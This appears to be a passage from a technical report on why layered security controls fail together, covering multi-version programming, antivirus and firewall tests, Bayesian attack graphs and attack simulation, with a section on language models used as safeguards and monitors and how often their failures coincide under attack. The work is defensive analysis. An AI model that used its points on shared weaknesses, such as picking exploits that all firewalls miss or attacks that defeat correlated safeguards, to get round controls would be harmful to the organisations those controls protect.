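*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports on 27 programs that students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote separately to one specification. The programs used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each had to pass 200 random tests to qualify and then ran on a million more. A program failed a test if it crashed or any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right in more than 99.9 percent of the tests.

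At least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post, gives 127 as the number expected if the programs failed independently. Three or more failed together on 704 tests, though on the same assumption, less than one such failure would be expected in a million tests from their individual failure rates. Eight programs failed together on two tests.

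These figures count each test once, no matter how many programs failed on it. Counting every pair of programs that failed on the same test gives 4,550 joint failures, compared with 128 expected if failures were independent, so the dependence ratio for pairs was about 36.

The pairs behind that average varied widely. One program from Virginia failed on 323 tests, and one from Irvine also failed on all of them, although less than one joint failure would be expected if failures were independent. Yet more than three quarters of the pairs with one program from each university never failed together, partly because some programs never failed at all. Distance between the teams did not protect against common mistakes, since in a preliminary analysis every fault shared by several programs appeared at both universities.

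Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved more than one program. But the same mistake did not always cause failures on the same tests. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically equivalent but can give a different answer after rounding. This caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made more than one program fail on only eight tests. Another mistake, involving three points on a straight line, caused one program to fail 231 tests and another to fail 37 of the same tests. Reading the code would have revealed the shared mistake in both cases, but running the tests was necessary to find out how often it made programs fail together.

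The experiment used one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson wrote that the result might not extend to other programs. Some supporters of the technique attacked the study anyway, and Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating its methods and claims in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The same data show that redundancy helped. According to the Centre for Software Reliability's *Diversity*, an overview of research at City University in London, groups of three programs that decided by majority vote were on average about ten times more reliable than single programs. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have been more than 600 times more reliable.

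### Antivirus engines

Many competing companies make antivirus engines, and one engine that recognizes a malicious file is enough to stop it. In *Diversity for Security*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) submitted each of 1,599 malicious files to 32 engines every day for up to 30 days through VirusTotal, a website that scans files with many engines. Decoy computers had collected the files between February and August 2008.

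Even the best engine failed to detect the file in 0.027 percent of its daily tests, and six engines failed in more than 10 percent. Bishop and colleagues left those six out, reasoning that no administrator would buy them and that including them would exaggerate the benefit of a second engine.

The other 26 engines form 325 pairs, of which 80 together detected every file on every day. So did 52 percent of the groups of three. But 14 of the 26 engines missed at least one file in common on the same day, so a customer who chose engines at random would have needed 15 to be sure of catching everything. The average engine failed at most about 4 percent of its detection tests, and at that rate 14 engines that failed independently would practically never miss the same file.

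*Diverse Protection Systems for Improving Security* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2012), a longer analysis of the same data, found that pairs of engines missed about ten times fewer files than single engines, on average. The published failure rates imply that the reduction would have been at least 20-fold if the engines had failed independently. Adding a second engine therefore helped substantially, but by at most half the factor that multiplying the failure rates would predict.

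The data also come close to measuring Eckhardt and Lee's difficulty function. At least three quarters of the files presented no difficulty at all for the ten best engines. But a few files were about as hard for the ten best as for all 32, and in every group Bishop and colleagues looked at, engines missed the hardest in at least half of the tests. Replacing poor engines with good ones removed most of the misses but not the ones the engines shared.

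The benefit also depends on how a company combines the alarms. When two of three engines had to agree before the system blocked a file, only 5 percent of groups detected every file, compared with 52 percent when one alarm was enough. Companies may still want to require agreement to limit false alarms, which the study could not measure because it used no harmless files.

Several features of the data make the exact figures an unreliable guide to other attacks. Some malware rewrites itself each time it spreads, so one hard-to-detect program may count as many files. VirusTotal passes submitted files to all the vendors, which helps engines that missed a file detect it later. The tests covered only the part of each product that compares files with known signatures, not the part that watches how programs behave.

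Cukier, Gashi and colleagues (2013), in *Does Malware Detection Improve With Diverse AntiVirus Products*, repeated the study with 922 files from August 2012 and 42 engines. Again no engine detected every file, and they concluded that the results were broadly consistent with the earlier ones. Over 23 days, 19 of the 42 engines stopped detecting at least one file, and one stopped detecting 139. The vendors may have removed signatures that caused false alarms or merged several signatures into one. An update can change how often two products fail together even when the customer changes nothing, so the dependence ratio needs to be remeasured.

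### Firewalls and intrusion prevention systems

The most useful public figures for layered defenses come from NSS Labs, a company that tested security products. *Correlation Of Detection Failures* (Frei, 2013) compared results for 37 products from 24 vendors. Testers ran up to 1,711 exploits (code or data that takes advantage of a software flaw) against firewalls and intrusion prevention systems, which inspect network traffic and block attacks. They ran 43 against antivirus products.

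Frei multiplied the failure rates of each pair of products and compared the result with the share of exploits that both had missed.

| Pair of products | Average failure rate of each | Both fail, if independent | Both failed | Dependence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two antivirus products, 2012 | 45.4% | 20.5% | 26.0% | 1.3 |
| Two firewalls, 2012 | 8.9% | 0.74% | 1.06% | 1.4 |
| Two intrusion prevention systems, 2012 | 5.6% | 0.29% | 0.77% | 2.6 |
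| Two firewalls, 2013 | 4.0% | 0.15% | 0.87% | 5.8 |
| Intrusion prevention system and firewall, both 2012 | 5.6% and 8.9% | 0.50% | 1.07% | 2.2 |
| Intrusion prevention system, 2012, and firewall, 2013 | 5.5% and 3.0% | 0.16% | 0.46% | 2.8 |

The ratio is lowest for antivirus products and highest for the 2013 firewalls, largely because the antivirus products failed far more often. Failures were about equally correlated in the two groups, with a phi coefficient of about 0.2 in each.

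Combining two kinds of product made little difference to the dependence ratio, which was 2.2 or 2.8 for an intrusion prevention system and a firewall, and 2.6 for two intrusion prevention systems. Frei attributes this to most vendors relying on the same research about new vulnerabilities and so having the same gaps. This is plausible, but the tests do not distinguish it from the possibility that some exploits are hard to recognize. Both kinds of product also examine the same network traffic. A sign-in check and a limit on outgoing data have much less in common, so these ratios may be a poor guide to the five controls in front of the model weights.

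Results varied widely among the 606 pairs Frei examined. Multiplying the two products' failure rates underestimated the joint failure rate for 91 percent of the pairs, by a factor of 6.1 on average. The factor exceeded 10 for about one pair in ten, and the largest was 87. Nineteen pairs blocked every exploit. A company that chose its second product by checking what the first one missed could therefore do much better than one that bought the two products with the best average scores.

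Adding even an average second product lowered the miss rate. Firewalls and intrusion prevention systems missed 5.8 percent of exploits on their own and 0.8 percent in pairs. The miss rate for antivirus products fell proportionally less, from 45.4 to 26 percent.

Multiplying the products' individual failure rates was least accurate for exploits that got past many products. The next table gives the results for the nine firewalls that NSS Labs tested in 2013.

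| Firewalls that missed the exploit | Exploits expected under independence | Exploits found |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 521 | 392 |
| At least 2 | 80 | 102 |
| At least 3 | 7 | 41 |
| At least 5 | 0 | 18 |
| All 9 | 0 | 8 |

Fewer exploits than expected got past at least one firewall, because the firewalls tended to miss the same exploits. The best firewall missed 31 exploits when used alone, and adding the other eight firewalls would have reduced that number only by a factor of about four.

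The last row can also be roughly compared with the beta-factor model. The average firewall missed 68 exploits, so the eight that all nine missed made up about 12 percent of its failures, or a β of roughly 0.12. That is about 12 times the β for pairs of pumps at nuclear plants, and more than 1,000 times the β at which multiplication would be roughly right for the five controls.

A test sample gives every exploit equal weight, but a targeted attacker has no reason to use them equally often. The eight exploits are only 0.5 percent of the sample, but an attacker who bought the same firewalls could find them in advance and use only those. Against that attacker, all nine firewalls would fail together almost every time. NSS Labs also used only exploits for known flaws. An attack through an undiscovered flaw might get past more products, since no vendor could have written a signature for it.

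However, an exploit that gets past the firewall still fails if the target software has been patched against it, which is why Frei recommends faster patching as a remedy for correlated detection failures. A firewall and a patching program may also fail together, for example when a vendor is slow to publish details of a flaw, but the NSS Labs figures do not measure this.

### Joint failures too rare to count

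Counting joint failures works only if they happen often enough to observe. The 1,599 files in the antivirus study gave at most 47,970 daily tests per engine. Bishop and colleagues warn that such data cannot support claims of failure rates below about 1 in 100,000. Many of the tests used the same file on consecutive days, so they provide less information than the same number of tests on different files would.

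Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, make a similar argument about aircraft and other systems where failure can kill. They conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent at the extremely low failure rates such systems require, and that other arguments for this assumption are too weak to replace experimental evidence.

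To be 95 percent confident that the probability of all five controls failing together is below 1 in 100,000, a company would need about 300,000 representative attacks without a single success. Human testers could not carry out that many, but measuring one pair of controls is more realistic. If each control fails one time in ten and the failures are independent, 1,000 attacks should produce about ten joint failures. A dependence ratio of 3 would raise that to about 30. Such a test could show that multiplying the two failure rates is wrong for that pair, but not how often all five controls fail together.

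### Controls that are AI models

An AI developer may use language models as controls, for example to review code or look for suspicious activity. A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* tests whether AI systems make different mistakes by repeating Knight and Leveson's experiment with programs the systems wrote.

Of the 48 AI-written programs that qualified, 27 made no mistakes in a million tests. The other 21 form 210 pairs, and in 121 of these both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Programs written with different coding tools, and usually with models from different companies, shared failures somewhat less often. They failed on exactly the same inputs in 55 percent of pairs, compared with 65 percent for pairs from the same tool, and 32 percent of pairs had no positive correlation, compared with 12 percent.

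Most of the joint failures came from one geometric error. The specification required the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. The error appeared in programs written by AI systems from several companies, and in all three programming languages.

The dependence ratio is hard to compare between studies because it varies with the number of programs. Among the 13 programs written in Pascal, two or more failed together on 419 inputs, compared with fewer than three expected under independence, a ratio of 155. For all 48 programs, the ratio was only 3.7. Adding programs raised the expected number of joint failures but hardly changed the observed number, because mostly the same inputs caused failures in every language. A ratio for "at least two of many" therefore shouldn't be used as the ratio for a particular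 pair.

Majority voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. However, one program, which failed 10,469 times, accounted for more than half of the original average. Voting is good at removing mistakes that only one program makes, but it could not remove the common geometry mistake. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs.

This experiment measured coding errors that nobody was trying to cause. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) studied safeguards under attack in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards*, measuring how closely the failures of seven safeguards around a language model coincided across 100 test cases. They also ran the same attack three times against the model without safeguards. Phi between pairs of these runs averaged 0.620, which gives a baseline for the correlation that appears even when there are no safeguards to share a weakness.

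Six of the seven safeguards form 15 pairs, with an average phi of 0.585. The seventh failed too rarely for its correlations to mean much. No pair was distinguishable from the baseline, although 0.585 would look like strong evidence of shared weaknesses if compared with zero.

Much of the correlation came from some cases being harder to defend than others. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated how much in two ways. After they adjusted for how often each case succeeded without safeguards, phi fell from 0.585 to 0.171, so difficulty accounted for 71 percent of the association. A statistical model in which difficulty was the only thing the safeguards shared gave a phi of 0.487, or 83 percent of the observed value. On a second language model with the same safeguards, the share that difficulty explained was only about half as large.

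The remaining association does not measure shared mechanisms, because each safeguard faced inputs prepared separately for it. Two safeguards could both fail on a case without any single input defeating both. The estimates were also imprecise: the typical 95 percent interval for a pair's phi was 0.34 wide, and repeated runs without safeguards differed by up to 0.09. Some of the variation came from inconsistent verdicts by the automated system that judged whether an attack had succeeded.

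For the same reason, it would be a mistake to put 0.585 into the formula for the joint failure of two controls, which requires a correlation between failures on the same input. To measure that correlation, a developer would have to record how every safeguard responds to each attack, including safeguards that would normally never see the attack because an earlier one blocked it.

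## Bayesian attack graphs

Joint failures are often too rare to count, but a security team can work out some of their causes from a description of its network. An attack graph maps the steps an attacker can take through a network and what each step requires. If two routes pass through the same machine, that machine appears once, with arrows leading to both routes. A Bayesian attack graph adds a probability to each step, which turns the graph into a Bayesian network.

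### From a network scan to a graph

Phillips and Swiler introduced attack graphs in 1998. In some early versions, each node represented the state of the whole network. Such graphs quickly become unmanageable, since 20 privileges that an attacker may or may not hold have more than a million possible combinations. Later graphs mostly have one node for each privilege or condition and one for each exploit. They assume monotonicity, which means that an attacker never gives up a privilege once gained. The order of the attacker's steps then matters much less, and the graph stays far smaller.

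Software builds the graph from three kinds of information. A vulnerability scanner lists the programs on each machine and their known flaws. Firewall settings and access lists show which machines can connect to which. A set of rules defines what each kind of attack requires and what it gives the attacker. For example, an attacker who controls one machine and can connect from it to a flawed service on another may gain control of the second machine. The software applies the rules until they produce nothing new. MulVAL, a widely used tool, treats this as a logic programming problem, according to *Thinking in Graphs* (2026). That paper describes AI agents for penetration testing that build their graph as they explore a network instead of listing every possibility first.

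*Cyclic Bayesian Attack Graphs* (Matthews, Mace and colleagues, 2020) describes scans of three test networks that imitated small companies. The results were passed to MulVAL to generate attack graphs. The networks had 10, 15 and 15 machines, and their graphs had 1,053, 2,234 and 2,341 nodes. Roughly half the nodes in a typical graph are plain facts, such as the presence of a flaw on a machine.

The graph can be no better than the scan and connection data used to build it. Wachter (2023) compared 70 named types of attack graph in *Graph Models for Cybersecurity* and found that problems listed in a 2005 survey, including how to obtain the necessary information, remained partly unsolved.

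### AND and OR nodes

An AND node requires all its parents. For example, exploiting a flaw takes both the flaw and a connection to the machine that has it. An OR node requires only one parent, as when either of two exploits gives control of the same server. If pⱼ is the probability that the exploit leading from parent j works, the usual table for an AND node is

P(success) = the product of all pⱼ if the attacker has every parent, otherwise 0

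An OR node uses a noisy-OR table without a leak probability, in which the causes are the parents the attacker has.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker gains a foothold on an employee's laptop with probability 0.2. From there, one exploit works against a server that stores encrypted model weights and another against the server that holds the key. Each works with probability 0.5, so each server has a marginal probability of compromise of 0.1. A thief who needs both the file and the key succeeds with probability

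0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05

Multiplying the two marginal probabilities gives 0.01, so the dependence ratio is 5. Now suppose instead that both servers hold unencrypted copies of the weights, and either is enough. The thief succeeds with probability

0.2 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.15

whereas treating the two servers as independent gives 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The shared laptop therefore raises the risk in the first case and lowers it in the second.

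Matthews and colleagues found the same kind of overestimate in part of a small company's graph, where two routes to a node shared an ancestor. The exact probability of reaching the node was 0.7104, but treating the routes as independent gave 0.7795.

### From Liu and Man to Poolsappasit, Dewri and Ray

Liu and Man first modeled an attack graph as a Bayesian network in 2005. They calculated the probability that an attacker could reach one state given the states already reached, and looked for the most probable combination of compromised machines. Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues show in *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2015) that this combination can mislead. In a small example with no sign of an attack, the most probable combination was one in which the attacker had already compromised everything except the final target.

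In 2008 Frigault, Lingyu Wang and colleagues showed how to fill in the conditional probability tables from scores for individual flaws. (Lingyu Wang is not the Wang who rebuilt FAIR as a network.) They also proposed a dynamic version, in which the scores change over time. Muñoz-González and colleagues consider the dynamic version unnecessary in practice, since scores change over days or weeks and an analyst can recalculate.

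Poolsappasit, Dewri and Ray (2012) built a risk management framework on the graph. It estimates risk before an attack, updates the estimate during one, and searches for a good set of countermeasures. However, according to Muñoz-González and colleagues, the algorithm proposed for the calculations is valid only for chains, in which each node leads to just one other. Later work on choosing countermeasures includes *Bayesian and Multi-Objective Decision Support for Incident Mitigation in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), which combines a Bayesian network with optimization.

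Poolsappasit and colleagues let an administrator give the attacker's starting node a probability below 1. Muñoz-González and colleagues object that a confirmed break-in on one route then raises the probability of compromise on every other route, even without evidence that the attacker took those routes. The objection is right if the starting node represents only attackers' control of their own computers, which is always true. But if it represents the presence of a capable attacker, the probabilities on other routes should rise, just as an attacker who has beaten one control is more likely to beat the next.

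### Static risk and updating on alerts

Static analysis calculates each machine's probability of compromise when there is no sign of an attack. In *Efficient Attack Graph Analysis through Approximate Inference*, Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues (2016) analyze a small company network with web, mail and database servers. They assume that an attacker is trying to get in, and find a 79.9 percent probability that the attacker reaches the database.

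Dynamic analysis adds evidence. If an alarm shows that the attacker has taken the mail server, the probability for the database rises to 84.8 percent. Patching the flaw that leads from the mail server to the database then cuts it to 24.2 percent.

This example assumes that the alarm is always right. *Bayesian Attack Model for Dynamic Risk Assessment* (Aguessy, Bettan and colleagues, 2016) instead adds a node for each sensor, with its own rates of false alarms and missed attacks. In the laptop example, suppose a sensor on the storage server raises an alarm in 80 percent of cases where the exploit succeeds and 5 percent of cases where it does not. After an alarm, the probability that the attacker controls the storage server rises from 0.1 to 0.64. The key server has no sensor, but its probability rises from 0.1 to 0.34, because the alarm is also evidence of a foothold on the laptop. The probability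 that the attacker controls both servers rises from 0.05 to 0.32, or falls to 0.011 if the sensor raises no alarm.

When sensors share a weak point, a lack of alerts is weaker evidence that no attack has occurred. An attacker who disables the system that collects the sensors' reports can block all their alerts, and separate error rates for each sensor do not account for this.

### Cycles

A Bayesian network cannot contain cycles, but attack graphs almost always do. Two machines that can attack each other are enough to form a cycle.

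Liu and Man assumed that an attacker never returns to a machine already compromised, and many later models use this assumption to delete arrows. Aguessy and colleagues point out that nobody knows which way an attacker will go, so a deleted arrow may be one the attacker needs. They instead list every path and give a machine a separate node for each path that reaches it. This keeps every possible attack, but the number of nodes grows very rapidly. They also use the probability of the most probable path as the machine's overall probability of compromise. For two paths that each succeed with probability 0.1, this gives 0.1, the Fréchet lower limit on the probability that at least one succeeds. In the laptop example the correct figure is 0.15.

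Matthews and colleagues leave the graph unchanged. Their algorithm works backward from each node and stops following a path when it would count the same node again. In the worst case, it took about 155 minutes to process 15,000 nodes. However, it gains speed by multiplying marginal probabilities where an exact calculation would use the joint distribution. Its average error against exact results was 0.011, but the comparison used only graphs with no cycles and at most 26 nodes.

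Giving each machine a separate node for each time step also removes cycles, since a machine compromised now can affect others only later. *Resilient Multi-Agent Target Localization and Tracking via BAG-Aware Mutual Information Maximization* (2026) uses this approach for a team of sensing devices that track a target. Each device's chance of compromise depends on which devices the attacker held at the previous step, and the model infers hidden compromises from monitoring data.

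### Exact and approximate calculations

Muñoz-González and colleagues estimated in 2015 that a table of every combination of states for a 40-node graph would take 8,192 gigabytes of memory. They therefore tested the junction tree algorithm, which groups nodes into clusters, arranges the clusters in a tree and passes intermediate results between them. The algorithm calculates exact probabilities and does not have to start again for each node.

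On random graphs of 130 nodes with at most two parents each, the junction tree method took less than a second on average. Liu and Man's approach, which eliminates variables one at a time without specifying an order, took almost 1,000 seconds. In 2016 tests by Muñoz-González and colleagues on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, the junction tree method ran out of memory beyond about 120 nodes when each node had up to three parents, and beyond about 80 when each had up to four.

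Inference is easier on graphs divided into clusters, which is encouraging because companies usually divide their networks into sections. With clusters of ten nodes, the junction tree method handled graphs of up to 1,000 nodes and took less than a second to update them after an alert.

For larger graphs, Muñoz-González and colleagues used loopy belief propagation, in which neighboring nodes exchange provisional results until the values stop changing. Running time grew in proportion to the number of nodes, and a 3,000-node graph took about 60 seconds on an ordinary laptop. The method is not guaranteed to converge, or to converge on the correct values, but it converged in all their tests. The typical error was below 0.03 for most random graphs and below 0.04 for clustered ones.

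They argue that this is accurate enough for deciding what to patch first, since the input probabilities are rough. It is too inaccurate for estimating the strength of a layered defense. If the true probability of theft is 1 in 1,000, an error of 0.03 is 30 times that probability.

### Shared flaws and stolen credentials

The standard model captures dependence that comes from shared routes. In the laptop example, the two exploits are related only because both start from the same foothold. Once the attacker has that foothold, each exploit works or fails independently. Muñoz-González and colleagues explicitly assume that exploiting a flaw on one machine does not change the probability of exploiting the same flaw on another.

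This is unrealistic if the two servers run the same software, because an attacker with a working exploit for one can probably use it on the other. An administrator's password that works on both servers would have a similar effect. The table compares these cases, keeping each server's marginal probability of compromise at 0.1. In the third row, an attacker with the foothold obtains such a password with probability 0.375. Otherwise, each exploit works with probability 0.2.

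| What the two servers share | Attacker takes both | Attacker takes at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| The laptop | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| The laptop and a password | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| The laptop and a flaw that works on both or neither | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The standard model gives the second row in every case, so if the thief needs both servers, the model may correct only part of the error from multiplying marginal probabilities.

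Ignoring the fact that servers share a flaw can also make a network look weaker than it is. In a textbook example used by Muñoz-González and colleagues, an attacker wants administrator rights on one of two servers that share a file-transfer flaw. The attacker can exploit the flaw on the target directly, or break into the other server first and attack the target from there. Treating each use of the flaw as independent gives a probability of success of 0.087. If the flaw works on both servers or on neither, the probability falls to 0.079, because the direct and indirect routes tend to fail together.

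The model also leaves out unknown flaws, social engineering, and insiders. Of the five routes to the weights considered earlier, which range from deceiving an employee to stealing a disk, a vulnerability scan could reliably find only a known flaw in remote access. Aguessy and colleagues add a small probability that an unknown attack compromises each machine. But they add it separately for each machine, so the model doesn't account for a single unknown flaw shared by all of them.

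The assumption of independence persists in *Host Attack Graph for Botnet Propagation* (Neagu, Sterian and Irofti, 2026). The paper simulates the spread of a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, by building a small attack graph for each machine with randomly assigned flaws. Each attempt to take over a machine is a separate random draw, so the simulation cannot reproduce the way malware spreads widely when one exploit works on many identical machines.

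An analyst can repair the model by adding a node for the flaw or password, with an arrow to every machine it affects. The diagram then has the same structure as the one for two approval controls and a sign-on service. It is difficult to estimate a probability for a flaw that nobody has discovered.

### k-zero-day safety and network diversity

In 2010, Lingyu Wang, Jajodia and colleagues proposed k-zero-day safety as a way around this problem. It counts how many different zero-day flaws an attacker would need to reach the target, rather than estimating how likely such flaws are. A zero-day flaw is one that the defenders do not yet know about, and each counts once, however many machines have it.

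Suppose one route to the weights passes through five machines that all run the same remote-access program, and another passes through two machines that run different programs. If an attacker has a zero-day flaw for any given program with probability 0.1, the standard model gives the long route a probability of 1 in 100,000 and the short one 1 in 100. A security team would then concentrate on the short route. But one flaw opens all five machines on the long route, so its real probability is 1 in 10. Counting the flaws each route requires correctly identifies the long route as the easier one, since it requires one flaw and the short route requires two. The network's k is the lowest count for any route, which here is 1.

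Calculating k exactly can take too long to be practical on a large network, but checking whether k exceeds a small number is feasible. Similarly, an analyst could count a stolen password once, no matter how many machines accept it.

The same researchers and others later proposed three measures of network diversity. The first, borrowed from ecology, is the effective number of different programs, which accounts for how unevenly they are distributed. If four machines run one program and a fifth runs another, the effective number is about 1.6. Because this measure ignores where the machines are, the second is the number of different programs an attacker must defeat divided by the number of steps. For the five-machine route, this is one program in five steps, or 0.2. The third uses a Bayesian network to calculate the attacker's probability of success if every program were different, divided by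 the probability with the programs actually in use. For the two servers with a common flaw, this is 0.05 / 0.10, or 0.5.

All these measures depend on which programs are counted as different. Separately developed products can still share weaknesses, as the firewall tests showed, so a high count is weaker evidence of safety than a low count is of danger.

The count also doesn't measure how hard each flaw is to find, and that difficulty is changing. Shaffer and Voicu (2026) report in *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* that researchers and companies published more than 48,000 software flaws in 2025, and that the latest median forecast for 2026 is 65,632, partly because AI is helping to find them. Attackers can presumably use AI to find flaws too, so a network that takes two zero-day flaws to compromise is probably less secure than it was a few years ago.

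### CVSS scores as probabilities

Most Bayesian attack graphs take their probabilities from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of known flaws from 0 to 10. A common method is to divide the score by ten. Neagu and colleagues still do this in 2026. They acknowledge that severity and the probability of exploitation are not linearly related, but consider the method sufficient for their simulations.

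Muñoz-González and colleagues prefer the part of the score that measures how easy a flaw is to exploit, and reduce any result of 1.0 to 0.95. Matthews and colleagues use only the attack complexity rating, converting low to 0.71, medium to 0.61 and high to 0.35. Under this scheme, even an attack on the hardest known flaw succeeds more than one time in three. These high inputs help explain results like the 79.9 percent for the database server.

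Shaffer and Voicu object that CVSS assigns numbers to verbal categories and then does arithmetic on them, so the result is only a ranking. CVSS is also a poor predictor of which flaws attackers exploit. The main alternative is the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a statistical model trained on records of real exploitation. Each day, it estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a particular flaw within the next 30 days.

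Estimates of an attacker's success depend heavily on whether the exploit probabilities come from CVSS or EPSS. *Pricing Cyber Risks Over Modern Networks via Bayesian Attack Graphs* (Zhang, Xu and Zhao, 2025) describes a smart home in which an attacker moves from a phone to a hub to a camera. The three flaws have CVSS scores of 7.8, 9.9 and 7.2 and EPSS probabilities of 0.02, 0.3 and 0.05. Dividing the CVSS scores by ten and multiplying them gives the attacker a 56 percent chance of reaching the camera. Multiplying the EPSS probabilities gives a 0.03 percent chance.

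In an attack graph, an arrow from the phone to the hub should represent the probability that someone who already controls this phone, and wants to go further, succeeds against this hub. Neither figure measures that. EPSS estimates the probability that anyone will exploit the flaw anywhere, and most flaws score low because few attackers try to exploit them, but an attacker halfway to a valuable target has a strong reason to try. EPSS is therefore a better guide to how often attacks begin than to how they continue, and using it for every step probably makes long routes look much too safe.

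Testing controls comes closer to measuring the probability that an attack graph needs. Shaffer and Voicu start with EPSS and reduce it according to how effective an organization's controls are. They estimate that effectiveness from expert opinion, then update it with logs, simulated attacks or penetration tests. They warn against relying on logs alone, because a control records only the attacks it detects. A control that stops 70 percent of attacks and fails to detect the rest would look almost perfect in its own logs. For an attack graph, testers would also need to start from the attacker's position at the beginning of each arrow, such as control of the laptop.

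Dependence remains a problem even with better inputs. When several controls protect against the same flaw, Shaffer and Voicu multiply their failure probabilities, which they say assumes independence. They also calculate how much assuming independence can overstate risk, rather than understate it. If 15 flaws in one software component each have a 2 percent probability of exploitation, treating them as independent gives a 26 percent probability that attackers exploit at least one, about 13 times the 2 percent from treating the component as a single unit.

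### Insurance prices from an attack graph

Zhang and colleagues use Bayesian attack graphs to set insurance premiums. Their main example is an industrial network with eight flaws. An attacker can enter through two of them, with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, and every later step succeeds with probability 0.1. The probability of reaching the central server is 0.000035, but a breach there costs 20,000 on average. A premium of 10.60 per policyholder covers the expected losses with a margin.

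A compromise of the building management system costs only 20 on average, but every route to the central server passes through that system. Raising the probability of the steps into it from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the premium to 49.58 under the simplest pricing rule, while the same change to the final step into the central server increases it only to 18.90. An insurer that looked only at the value of each machine would miss how much the building management system affects the premium.

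The example also contains the omission common to these models. Two consecutive steps have the same flaw number, but an attacker who has just exploited that flaw has only a 0.1 probability of succeeding the second time. Unless the repeated number is a misprint, the second step should be much easier. If it were certain to succeed, the probability of completing both steps would be ten times higher.

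Zhang and colleagues do allow for flaws shared between companies. They simulate 500 policyholders with similar networks, first with independent attacks and then with the two entry flaws exploited at all the companies or at none. The average ratio of claims to premiums hardly changes, but the 90th percentile rises from 0.75 to 1.36, so the insurer loses money in a year that bad instead of making a profit. The median falls from 0.23 to zero because in 72 percent of cases attackers exploit neither entry flaw and nobody makes a claim.

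Their calculation probably understates the effect, because they model only the entry flaws as shared by all the policyholders and treat the later steps as independent between companies. Companies that use the same building management software would also share its flaws.

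## Probabilistic attack simulation on models of an organization's systems

Researchers at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm simulate attacks on a model of an organization. The model can include facts that a vulnerability scan misses, such as that one account gives access to 100 machines or that an employee tends to click on bad links. An analyst enters the organization's computers, accounts, users, data and defenses, and the connections between them. Software then generates the attack steps from a library of attack logic written by specialists. The simulation runs many times with different random outcomes to estimate a distribution of the time an attacker would need to reach each asset.

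### From CySeMoL to the Meta Attack Language

An early version of the approach was the Cyber Security Modeling Language (CySeMoL), which KTH describes as a combination of Bayesian attack graphs with system models drawn in UML, a standard notation for software design. It produces a "heat map" of how difficult each asset is for a stereotyped attacker to compromise from a particular entry point. Holm, Ekstedt and colleagues (2014) explain in the tool's manual that users only have to model their assets and connections, because the tool includes figures for how attacks and defenses affect one another. Some of these figures are expert judgments. A successor, P2CySeMoL, can quickly calculate results for large models (Holm, Shahzad and colleagues, 2015).

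Xiong, Hacks and Lagerström write in *A Method for Assigning Probability Distributions in Attack Simulation Languages* (2021) that these tools were difficult to change and reuse. KTH researchers therefore introduced the Meta Attack Language (MAL) in 2018. MAL is used to write other languages, each containing the attack logic for one kind of system. According to KTH's *MAL (the Meta Attack Language)*, this avoids having to build a new attack graph for every system of the same kind. These languages include coreLang for general IT, powerLang for electricity companies and AWSLang for Amazon's cloud.

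Another, enterpriseLang, covers corporate IT and takes its attack steps and defenses from the MITRE ATT&CK catalog. It has 12 main types of asset, such as users, computers and firewalls. Ten narrower types, such as Windows administrator accounts, inherit the attack steps and defenses of a main type.

The Swedish company foreseeti developed securiCAD, a commercial program for running these simulations. Languages written in MAL can run in it, as Lagerström (2021) explains in *A Flexible Simulation Framework For Modeling Cyber Attacks*.

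### A small MAL model

Xiong and colleagues illustrate enterpriseLang with a phishing attack. The model's five assets are a user, a computer, an operating system, a browser and a service (any program the operating system runs). Associations connect them. The user uses the computer, the computer operates the operating system, the operating system runs the service, and the browser accesses the service.

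The attack has three steps, each with its own defense. A phishing link arrives in the browser (restrictions on web content), the user opens it (user training), and the attacker exploits a flaw in the service (exploit protection).

The language defines a route from the user to the computer, its operating system and the services it runs. The software follows every such route in the model, so the analyst does not have to draw the arrows between these steps. If a user has two computers with ten services each, one click leads to 20 possible exploits.

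As in a Bayesian attack graph, every attack step is either an AND step, which requires all its parents, or an OR step, which requires only one. Each step in the phishing example has only one parent, so the type makes no difference.

A step can also have a time to compromise, which is the time an attacker needs to complete it after meeting its requirements. Xiong and colleagues suppose that published sources put the probability of exploiting the service within one day at 71.2 percent. They represent this as

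Bernoulli(0.712) × Exponential(1)

On the usual reading, the simulation first decides whether the exploit can work at all, which it can in 71.2 percent of runs. It then draws a time that averages one day. But this formula does not reproduce the published figure, because some of the successful exploits take longer than a day. The probability of success within one day is

0.712 × (1 − e⁻¹) = 0.45

and 71.2 percent is the probability of success eventually. Even a good source can therefore produce a wrong input if the analyst confuses the two.

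Defenses can also have probabilities. If exploit protection works in half the runs, the attacker's probability of success within a day falls from 0.45 to about 0.23. Defenses in the original enterpriseLang had no probabilities. Each one either blocked a step completely or did nothing, and the attacker completed every unblocked step instantly.

At the start of each run, the simulation draws a state for every defense and a time for every step. It uses these values to calculate when the attacker completes each step. The attacker starts an OR step as soon as any one of its parents is complete, and an AND step once all of its parents are complete. Each step's completion time is its start time plus the time drawn for it. *System Attack Modeling Techniques Critical Information Infrastructure* (2021) describes this as a deterministic algorithm inside a Monte Carlo simulation. The estimated probability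 that an asset is compromised within 30 days is the share of runs in which the attacker reaches it by day 30.
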